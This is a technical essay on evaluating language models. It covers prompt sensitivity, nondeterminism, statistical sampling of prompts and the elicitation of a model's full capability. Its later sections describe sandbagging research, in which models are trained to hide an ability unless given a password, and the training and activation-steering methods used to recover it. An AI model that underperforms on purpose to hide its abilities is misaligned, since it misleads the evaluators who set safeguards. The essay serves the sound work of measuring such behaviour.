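A chatbot's reply also depends on software outside the model. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The name worked normally in the company's developer interface, so the fault was in the ChatGPT product. A tester who had asked ChatGPT to repeat the name would have recorded a failure unrelated to the model's ability to copy text.

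Software can also change the input. Models use control tokens to mark, for example, the end of a document or the start of a user's message. If a tester asks a model to repeat the characters of one of these markers, the software may delete them to prevent users from faking a new message, and the model then receives a request to repeat nothing. Other programs convert the characters into ordinary tokens, or into the control token itself. With an open model, a tester can check which of these happened by printing the tokens that the model receives.

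Companies often add hidden instructions too, for example to keep answers short or not to reproduce long passages. If a chatbot refuses to copy a page of text, the tester can send the same request to the model without those instructions.

Short output limits are another problem, and may have caused the failures in the number-copying tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed 32 tokens for ordinary answers and 256 for step-by-step reasoning, while Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. A model that needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem would fail under either of the shorter limits. If testers count cut-off replies separately from wrong ones, readers can see how many failures the limit may have caused.

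### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding, which most systems offer as a temperature of zero, should give the same reply every time, but it often doesn't. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such differences are normally tiny in a language model, but they can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens it writes. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from there.

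A model can give different replies to the same request at temperature zero, even on the same server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to batching. Servers process requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the calculations, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, they got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical, but one task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

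The effect on scores can be large when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on the AIME 2024 maths contest had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across these setups. The contest has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to 0 on the contest and 0.1 on the larger set.

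In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the number format, from one 16-bit type to another. This changed the output text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. In the smallest model, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the replies diverged, compared with 5.9 in matched prompts whose replies stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of narrow margins behind copying errors.

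A change in the text of an answer doesn't always change its score. For Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format changed whether the answer was right on 19% of school maths problems. On programming problems, the text was identical only 26.2% of the time, but the pass or fail result was the same 97.6% of the time. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 wrote between 3 and 10 versions of the same program in 50 runs, differing only in details such as variable names and comments.

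For short tasks, this variation is usually much smaller than the effect of wording. In the tool-call tests, at most 2.7% of items ever changed between runs of the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't necessarily reduce the variation in longer tasks with many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score between runs was 1.2 points at temperature zero and 0.7 at a temperature of 0.6. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, so testers have to run them several times to measure how much their answers vary.

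## How to estimate performance across many prompts

Careful scoring removes only some of the effect of wording, so measuring how well a model does in general takes more than one prompt. Pollsters can't interview everyone, so they define a population, draw a random sample from it and work out how far off the result could be. Testers can do the same with prompt templates.

### Choosing the population

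The population is every template the tester would accept as a way of presenting the task. For the question about the liquid metal, it could be all layouts of one instruction, all instructions a careful researcher might write, or the messages a company's customers send. A model might average 85% on the first, 75% on the second and 60% on the third. All three figures could be correct, so an "average over prompts" means little unless the tester specifies which prompts it covers.

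This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement concerned with how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the tester considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate language learners' replies. In that paper, a paraphrase that adds a rating criterion counts as a different instrument, not as another prompt. Rerunning one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

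Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all templates to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. In his MMLU test, accuracy under four templates that met this rule ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of its replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

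*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) defines a wider population of prompts, allowing changes to the output format and the worked examples as well as to the phrasing. Scores usually vary more across a wider population, so two teams can report very different sensitivity for the same model and both be correct.

### Matching the summary to the purpose

A tester who has scores for many templates can summarise them in several ways. The uses of the three quantiles below follow *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

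| Summary | Meaning | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Expected score on a randomly drawn prompt | Comparing general-purpose models |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance between one prompt's score and the mean | Planning a test, or judging a result from one prompt |
| Median | Half of the prompts score at least this much | Describing typical performance |
| 5% quantile | About 95% of prompts score at least this much | Products whose users know little about writing prompts |
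| 95% quantile | About 5% of prompts score at least this much | Estimating what an expert prompt writer could achieve |
| Best score | Highest score on any prompt tried | Products built around one fixed template |
| Worst score | Lowest score on any prompt tried | Uses where failure under any accepted wording is serious |

The best and worst scores depend on how many prompts the tester tries. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 10 prompts would score about 0.78 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.83. The mean and the middle quantiles don't change systematically with the number of prompts, so they are easier to compare between studies. One broken template can also determine the worst score, but it hardly affects the median.

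### Error from prompts and error from items

An estimate of the mean can be wrong because the tester happened to draw unusually good or bad prompts, or because the items happened to be unusually easy or hard. If the tester draws m prompts and spreads n items evenly over them, using each item once, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

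Here s is the standard deviation between prompts and p is the average accuracy. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean. With an accuracy of 0.70 and a standard deviation between prompts of 0.05, four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Calls to the model | Variance from prompts | Variance from items | Standard error |
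|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 500 items | 500 | 0.00250 | 0.00042 | 0.054 |
| 10 prompts, 50 new items each | 500 | 0.00025 | 0.00042 | 0.026 |
| 500 prompts, 1 new item each | 500 | 0.000005 | 0.00042 | 0.021 |
| 1 prompt, 5,000 items | 5,000 | 0.00250 | 0.00004 | 0.050 |

Splitting the same 500 calls over ten prompts halves the error. Using ten times as many items with a single prompt barely reduces it.

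A tester who ignores the choice of prompt would calculate a standard error of about 0.02 for the first design. The usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, would contain the true mean only about 54% of the time. With 5,000 items, the interval would be narrower and contain the true mean only about 20% of the time. Messing found the same pattern when he used language models to judge replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably reliable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

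The formula assumes that the tester draws prompts independently from the population and draws items at random from a large pool. It also needs a value for s, which the standard deviation of the raw scores overestimates. In the ten-prompt design, the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, but the ten scores would have one of about 0.082 because each score comes from only 50 items. The tester can estimate the standard error without knowing s by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of 10, which gives 0.026.

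### When prompts share the same items

Most studies give every prompt the same items, which changes the calculation. A hard item is then hard under all ten prompts, so ten replies to it contain less information than replies to ten different items. For one model, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{Nm}$$

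where N is the number of different items. The first term covers stable differences in difficulty. The last covers items that are easier under some prompts than others, along with randomness in single replies. Romanou and colleagues use a similar split into items, prompts and runs.

In the example, the total variance of a single answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose 0.15 of it comes from item difficulty, 0.0025 from prompts and 0.0575 from other sources. Asking the same 50 items under ten prompts takes 500 calls and gives a standard error of 0.058, slightly worse than one prompt with 500 items. Asking all 500 items under all ten prompts takes 5,000 calls and gives 0.024, hardly better than the 0.026 available with a tenth as many calls.

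Treating repeated replies as separate items therefore makes a result look too precise. With the 50 shared items, this would give a standard error of about 0.02 instead of 0.058. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, cites work by Miller in which the correct standard error can be more than three times the one testers usually report.

Sharing items does help when comparing two prompts, because item difficulty cancels out. In this example, with 50 items per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.091 with different items and 0.048 with shared items.

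The item term also disappears if the tester wants to describe performance only on those particular items, which makes the standard error for the 50 shared items 0.019. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on the particular items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy.

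The best way to spend a budget depends on the sizes of these terms, which a small pilot can estimate. On MMLU, Messing's four accepted templates hardly differed, so his method used its calls on new items until it had used all 200, and only then added prompts. At larger budgets, its error was roughly half that of a design that used only one prompt. Running every item three times under one prompt was the worst use of the budget, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of his method.

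### Rankings under thousands of templates

Mizrahi and colleagues, whose study supplied the rhyming example, also measured how much the choice of template affects rankings. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write instruction templates for 25 tasks in three ways: by rephrasing the original, by describing the task step by step before writing a template, and by doing this in separate stages with examples. People then removed the faulty templates, 10% of those for ten simple language tasks and 16% of those for 15 harder tasks. The full study covers 20 models and about 6.5 million answers, using the remaining templates and human-written ones for 14 more tasks.

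Kendall's W measures how closely the templates agree on the ranking of the models. It is 1 if every template ranks them in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one template and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates put the models in mostly opposite orders. But 240 templates form 28,680 pairs, so finding one such pair is weaker evidence than a low W.

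They argue that no single number suits everyone. Developers who need one good template should compare best scores, and should check the winning template on new items, because a template can win partly by luck. Developers of general models should report the average. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

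Of the two imaginary models from earlier, model A (best 0.90, average 0.58) has a combined score of 0.90 × 0.68 = 0.61. Model B, which gets 0.65 on every prompt, has a combined score of 0.65, slightly higher than A's. The formula is one reasonable compromise among many, and a heavier penalty would suit a platform where the worst-served users matter more.

On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original template differed from the top three by average or best score. Mizrahi and colleagues also ran a smaller test of four OpenAI models. To limit computation, they estimated each model's average by drawing a random template for each item and repeating the whole test 20 times. The original template scored above that average in 72.5% of cases. Habba and colleagues later found that MMLU's original prompt gave Mistral a similar advantage.

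The low agreement on the simple tasks probably overstates the problem for other tests. The researchers chose the ten tasks with the lowest scores in the original benchmark, and each task had at most 100 items, so a few answers could change the order of closely matched models. They also used exact matching on the harder tasks, and Hua and colleagues found that more flexible scoring makes rankings more stable. These limitations don't affect the argument for choosing a summary by its purpose.

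### Estimating 100 templates from a few answers each

Running 100 templates on a full benchmark costs 100 times as much as running one. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, estimates the whole range of scores from a small share of those runs. It uses a form of item response theory in which each template i has a quality θ_i and each question j has a difficulty β_j:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

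On a question with difficulty 0.2, a template with quality 1.0 has a 69% chance of producing a right answer and one with quality −0.5 has a 33% chance. The method has four steps:

1. Pick template–question pairs so that every template, and every question, gets about the same number of trials.
2. Run those pairs and mark the answers.
3. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the marks. The fit can also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding of its text, so that similar templates inform one another.
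4. Estimate each template's score by keeping the real marks and filling the gaps with predicted probabilities. Then read off the median or any other quantile.

If a language model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly using a template, and the fitted model predicts an average score of 0.60 on the other 90, the template's estimated score is (7 + 0.60 × 90) / 100 = 0.61.

Averaging each template's marks makes the range of scores look far too wide when each template gets few questions. With 200 trials spread over 100 templates, for example, each template gets two questions and can score only 0, 50 or 100%. PromptEval was more accurate than this averaging on MMLU and on the two sets of tasks with templates from Mizrahi and colleagues. About 200 trials per task, roughly 1% of the full number, were enough for a good estimate of the median, but the 5% and 95% quantiles needed more. On MMLU, PromptEval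 accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates with about as many trials as two ordinary runs, and Maia Polo and colleagues say it usually needs as many as two to four.

The same project ran 15 open models on MMLU under all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores varied fairly little across templates, and Llama 3 70B came first with every template. Within single subjects, most models' scores varied by around 10 points. As in DOVE, different models did well with different templates. Templates also affect models used as judges. When GPT-4o-mini compared four similar models using 100 versions of its grading instructions, 36% of the versions changed the ranking.

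PromptEval's simplest form assumes that if a template helps on one question, it helps on all of them. Paraphrases and layouts often help on some questions and hurt on others, and the fitted model treats this variation as noise. That may have little effect on the estimate of a template's average score, but it makes predictions for single questions unreliable. The method also has less of an advantage over simple averaging when there are fewer templates, as the researchers found when they kept only a fifth of them. And it takes the list of templates as given, so any flaws in the list affect its estimates.

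### Estimating how many prompts are enough

PromptEval's user still has to decide how many prompts to include. Lior and colleagues call a sample of prompts reliable if its mean and variance are both likely to be close to those of the whole population. They suggest an error of at most 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, with a probability of at least 90%. Their recipe is:

1. Set the permitted error and the probability.
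2. Define the population of prompts.
3. Run one reference model on many prompts, such as 100. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n prompts and record how far their averages fall from the average of all 100. Choose the smallest n for which nearly all subsets are close enough.
4. Test every model on n random prompts and report the range of scores as well as the middle.

They applied this to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could have chosen a prompt that made a preferred model win. The number of prompts needed varied with both the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as the 70B Llama model, which suggests that evaluators can use a cheaper model to find a safe number of prompts for a more expensive one, though this comparison covers only one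 model family.

Step 3 can stop at too few prompts because it compares subsets of the 100 prompts with the full 100. As the formula above shows, the difference must shrink to zero as n approaches 100, however varied the population is. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the recipe would stop at about 50 prompts, but getting equally close to the mean of a very large population would take nearly 100. When prompts vary less, the recipe works better, and at a standard deviation of 0.02 the two numbers are about 13 and 15.

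The permitted error of 0.01 is also too large for estimating the variance. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the variance is 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would fall within it. A tester who cares about the spread should set a separate error limit for it.

### Inferring capability as a hidden quantity

These methods describe scores, while Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, try to estimate the capability behind them. They start from the equation given earlier, which adds a wording-dependent shift to the true score, and assume that these shifts average to zero over all natural wordings.

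If a benchmark uses only one style of wording, a model that scores 75% could have a true accuracy of 75% if the style is neutral, or 70% if the style adds 5 points. Testing random paraphrases of each question distinguishes these cases, provided the paraphrases cover the natural wordings reasonably well.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using paraphrases from Mizrahi and colleagues. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the benchmark's own wording gave a systematically different score from the average over paraphrases, by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording gave a score below that average for one Llama model and above it for a Qwen and a Gemma model. The differences were smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, at most 8 points on film recommendations and GPQA.

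To estimate accuracy across many prompts, the tester averages each question's scores over all its paraphrases, then draws questions at random with replacement and averages their scores. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these averages gives a 95% confidence interval. This procedure, called a clustered bootstrap, treats each question and its paraphrases as one unit, so it doesn't count repeated replies to the same question as separate items. It needs few assumptions, but if all the questions share the same few templates, the interval leaves out the error from choosing those templates.

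If the hidden quantity is ability, they use an adaptive test, like those in some computerised exams:

1. Use earlier answers from other models to estimate each question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.
2. Start with a guess at the model's ability θ.
3. Choose the unused question that would be most informative at that ability.
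4. Ask it in m random wordings and average the marks.
5. Update the estimate, and repeat until it is precise enough or the budget runs out.

The information in a question is

$$I(\theta) = m\,a^2 P(1-P), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is about five times as informative as an equally discriminating one that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly, because information is proportional to the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while 0.95 × 0.05 is about 0.05). In the experiments, the adaptive test needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach a similar standard error. Its rankings mostly agreed with those based on accuracy, but it separated some models more clearly. One Qwen model stood out on a sarcasm task because it did well on the harder questions.

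The saving doesn't include the answers needed to estimate the difficulties, which ideally come from a large and representative set of models. The formula may also exaggerate precision, because it treats answers to 20 wordings of a question as independent, even though a model that gets all 20 right may simply know that one fact. An ability of 0.8 has meaning only relative to the models and questions that set the scale. For telling the public how often a model succeeds, accuracy with a clustered interval is easier to defend. The adaptive test makes more sense for ranking many models on a large stock of questions with known difficulties.

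### Looking at each question separately

An average over prompts may not show how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose two models both average 60%. The first answers 60% of questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while the second has a 60% chance of answering correctly on every wording of every question. If each question is asked in five wordings, the first model gets all five right for 60% of questions, and the second for about 8%.

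In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of each question's wordings that a model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility. They tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two other models checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

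On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, four models had overall accuracies within 2.8 points of one another, but the share of questions they answered correctly under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, 53% changed order depending on whether the models had to answer correctly under at least one of five wordings or under all five.

Random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement between answers to different wordings. Two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same wording of a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings. Changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating the run in 11 of 12 such comparisons. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right.

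A tester can get much of this information by asking half of the questions in two wordings each, which takes no more prompts than one ordinary run. This method estimated the average about as precisely as ordinary accuracy did on every benchmark except the small MATH-500. But "right under every wording" covers only the wordings tried. Trying more can remove questions from that group but never add any, so studies with different numbers of paraphrases aren't directly comparable.

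### Objections to averaging over prompts

Paraphrases can change the task, as some did in Thomas and Thomas's test of mathematical theorems, so checking them helps. Human reviewers agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed, but these were ordinary questions, whose meaning is easier to preserve than a theorem's. After setting aside one task with a scoring error, Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing faulty templates hardly changed their rankings (rank correlations were about 0.95 or higher), but they had around 200 templates per task. Small samples need checking by hand because one faulty template can decide the outcome when there are only five, as the fifth could have in Messing's test, or when the reported result is the worst score.

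Paraphrases written by a language model may not resemble what people write, and this objection is harder to answer. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, human-written templates also changed the rankings, so the effect isn't limited to machine-written text. But researchers wrote those templates. PromptEval and the 2025 framework also reuse many of the same machine-written templates, so the three studies are less independent than they look. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of wordings doesn't reflect how often real users choose each one. A company with records of its users' messages could sample from those instead.

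Usage records would also address the complaint that an average includes prompts nobody would use. Suppose nine requests in ten use one common phrasing, on which a model scores 80%, and the rest use nine rare phrasings, on which it scores 40%. Weighting all ten phrasings equally gives 44%, but weighting them by use gives 76%. Without usage data, the tester can at least describe the population of prompts and publish the score for each template, so that readers can apply their own weights.

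Varying the prompt needn't require extra trials. This matters because cost is the most practical objection to using many prompts, especially in tests of agents, where a model works through many steps with software tools and a single trial can be expensive. In a test with 89 tasks and the same accuracy and spread as in the earlier example, using one prompt for all tasks gives a standard error of 0.070. Drawing a new prompt for each task reduces it to 0.049 with the same 89 trials. The overall estimate is more precise, but the tester can't tell which prompts worked well.

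Varying an agent's harness, the program that gives it instructions and tools and runs its steps, takes more work. Messing, who treats harnesses as a kind of prompt, reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When he also accounted for variation from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

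### Use by testing organisations

Testing organisations have begun to use these statistical methods, but mostly to account for variation in questions rather than prompts. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report by Keller and colleagues uses a statistical model to estimate the underlying capability of 22 language models. NIST's *New Report* explains that some pairs of models differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. That comparison covers only variation in questions, so the choice of prompt remains a separate source of error. NIST has also drafted guidance on running benchmarks, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on it until the end of March 2026.

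*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It advises testers to score all models in the same way, but to let the purpose of the test determine whether all models get the same prompt. It also advises them to use prompts that resemble real use where practical, and to weigh thoroughness against cost. It does not cover tests of agents.

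Messing surveyed ten published benchmarks and found that none reported how much of the uncertainty in its scores came from the prompt.

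## How to look for the most a model can do

An average over prompts describes how a model does in ordinary use. Many safety decisions depend instead on the best performance someone could get from it, because developers choose safeguards based on what they believe a model can do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three of the company's new models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI fits its safeguards to that profile. If a test misses an ability, a company could release a model with safeguards that are too weak.

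Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the deliberate search for a model's best performance. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for it in its guidelines. Someone who steals a model, or who works for its developer, could train it further. Users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools. An outside tester may worry that the developer has altered the model so that it fails the test's particular tasks but keeps most of the ability. METR therefore tries to measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work.

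### Six methods and what each can add

Testers have six main methods, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Any of them can raise a score by giving the model part of the ability being tested instead of revealing what it can already do.

| Method | What a gain shows | How it could add ability |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | The model could already do the task, but the first prompt didn't get it to | The prompt contains the answer or a crucial step |
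| Worked examples | The model can do the task once it is clear what the task is | The examples teach a method or overlap with the test |
| Longer reasoning | The model can reach the answer with more computation | The tester gives hints or feedback along the way |
| Repeated attempts | The model can produce the right answer, perhaps rarely | Someone else has to recognise which answer is right |
| Tools | The model can do the task together with the tool | The tool does the hard part |
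| Further training | The ability was already present, or was easy to add | The training teaches the task |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a success counts only if the prompt doesn't itself provide the capability, a rule much like Harding and Sharadin's. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. METR has a similar rule for background facts. It accepts telling the model today's date or how its tools work, because the same text would help with any task, but rejects hints that help with only one task.

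Worked examples are harder to classify. They can raise accuracy just by moving a badly placed threshold, as they did for the small model that always answered YES, but they can also show the model a method it would not otherwise have used.

When a model uses tools, its score measures what the model and the tools can do together. A model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers by running a Python program shows that it can write the program, not that it can multiply. For a safety test, this combined ability is usually the right thing to measure, since a real user would have Python too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It says research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold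 increase in training computation.

### How much the computing budget matters

A model working as an agent may need hundreds of steps, so a limit on tokens can stop it before it finishes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version of the test it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved.

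Larger budgets substantially raised scores on hard maths, on command-line tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Letting the model submit more than one answer helped on every benchmark. Telling it whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software repair tasks.

That feedback is outside information. A hacker would realistically have it, because they can see whether an attack has worked. Someone asking a hard science question usually has no one to mark the answers, so the version without feedback is the fairer measure for such questions. McFadyen and colleagues also left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which a model with feedback could have solved by trying every option.

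A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate enough to change a risk assessment. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The institute illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5 points.

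The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon for 80% success rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

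The institute therefore treats capability as a curve of score against token budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor handling of long records can also flatten it. More tokens don't help on every task. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

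### Repeated attempts, and what no success shows

A tester can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with plain questions and least with tasks in which the model keeps changing the same computer environment.

Suppose a tester has recorded n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, and wants to know how often a batch of k attempts would include at least one success. The usual estimate is

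$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible batches that contain only failures. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, there are 184,756 possible batches of 10, and 92,378 of them leave out the success. The estimated chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This estimate is very uncertain. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.1% to 25%, so the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 94%.

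The estimate also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Tests can do this for a program, but not for an essay or a medical diagnosis. When the answer is easy to guess, a high figure is weak evidence of capability. On a four-option question, random guessing produces the right answer at least once in 94% of batches of 10 attempts.

Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a tester can therefore rule out only success rates above about 3%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

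A rate well below 3% can still matter. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would fail all 100 attempts 90% of the time, but would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The attempts needn't be expensive, as the institute's hacking runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens.

The 3% limit applies only to the prompt, budget and tools used in those 100 attempts. It is also valid only if the attempts are independent, and 100 greedy runs of one prompt are not.

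### Models trained to hide an ability

A tester who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the search was too weak or the ability was missing. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with an ability they knew was there. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what a perfect search would find. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

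They did this for programming, maths, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, using models with about 7 billion parameters. These were the main results:

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good worked solution | Often most of the hidden ability, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred right answers | Most of the hidden ability on MMLU |
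| Solutions from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's level, but less than the full ability, however many solutions they used |
| Only a way to mark answers, with a fairly good starting point | Most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors |
| Only a way to mark answers, with a poor starting point | Much less, and sometimes nothing |

The first result is good evidence that training can reveal an existing ability rather than add a new one, because a single solution can't teach a model to program. MMLU probably needed more data because each answer is one letter, which gives the model less to learn from than a whole program.

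In the last two rows, the testers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In one form, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the testers trained it on the best 64. This can work only if some of the solutions are good. In maths, the hidden state imitated a weak model that rarely produced good solutions.

The result for weaker solutions matters in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on an earlier Claude's answers, which may have left some of its ability hidden. If a model becomes better than the people or models that write its training examples, perhaps no one will be able to write good enough examples.

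Training a model on one kind of problem that the researchers had locked behind a password usually unlocked other locked kinds too, even when each had its own password. Training on problems that had not been locked worked poorly. A tester should therefore train the model on examples close to the ability being tested.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared more methods on models of this kind. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that steering the hidden states failed in that comparison, while prompting and further training could both recover hidden abilities, though only training worked for programming.

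Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because it moved the hidden states by the wrong amount. Their own method sets the position along a direction to a chosen value:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

Here h is the hidden state, v is a direction of length 1, and t is the position along v found in runs where the model performs well. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way, to roughly +30, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0 recovered only 26% of the gap in accuracy, because 0 is below this threshold.

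Across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as training did. But Le and colleagues took t from runs that included the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. They say t could come from a few honest examples instead. Their method also failed on models whose developers had used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that diverts the hidden states again at every step. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still called further training the most widely adopted approach.

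### When training adds something new

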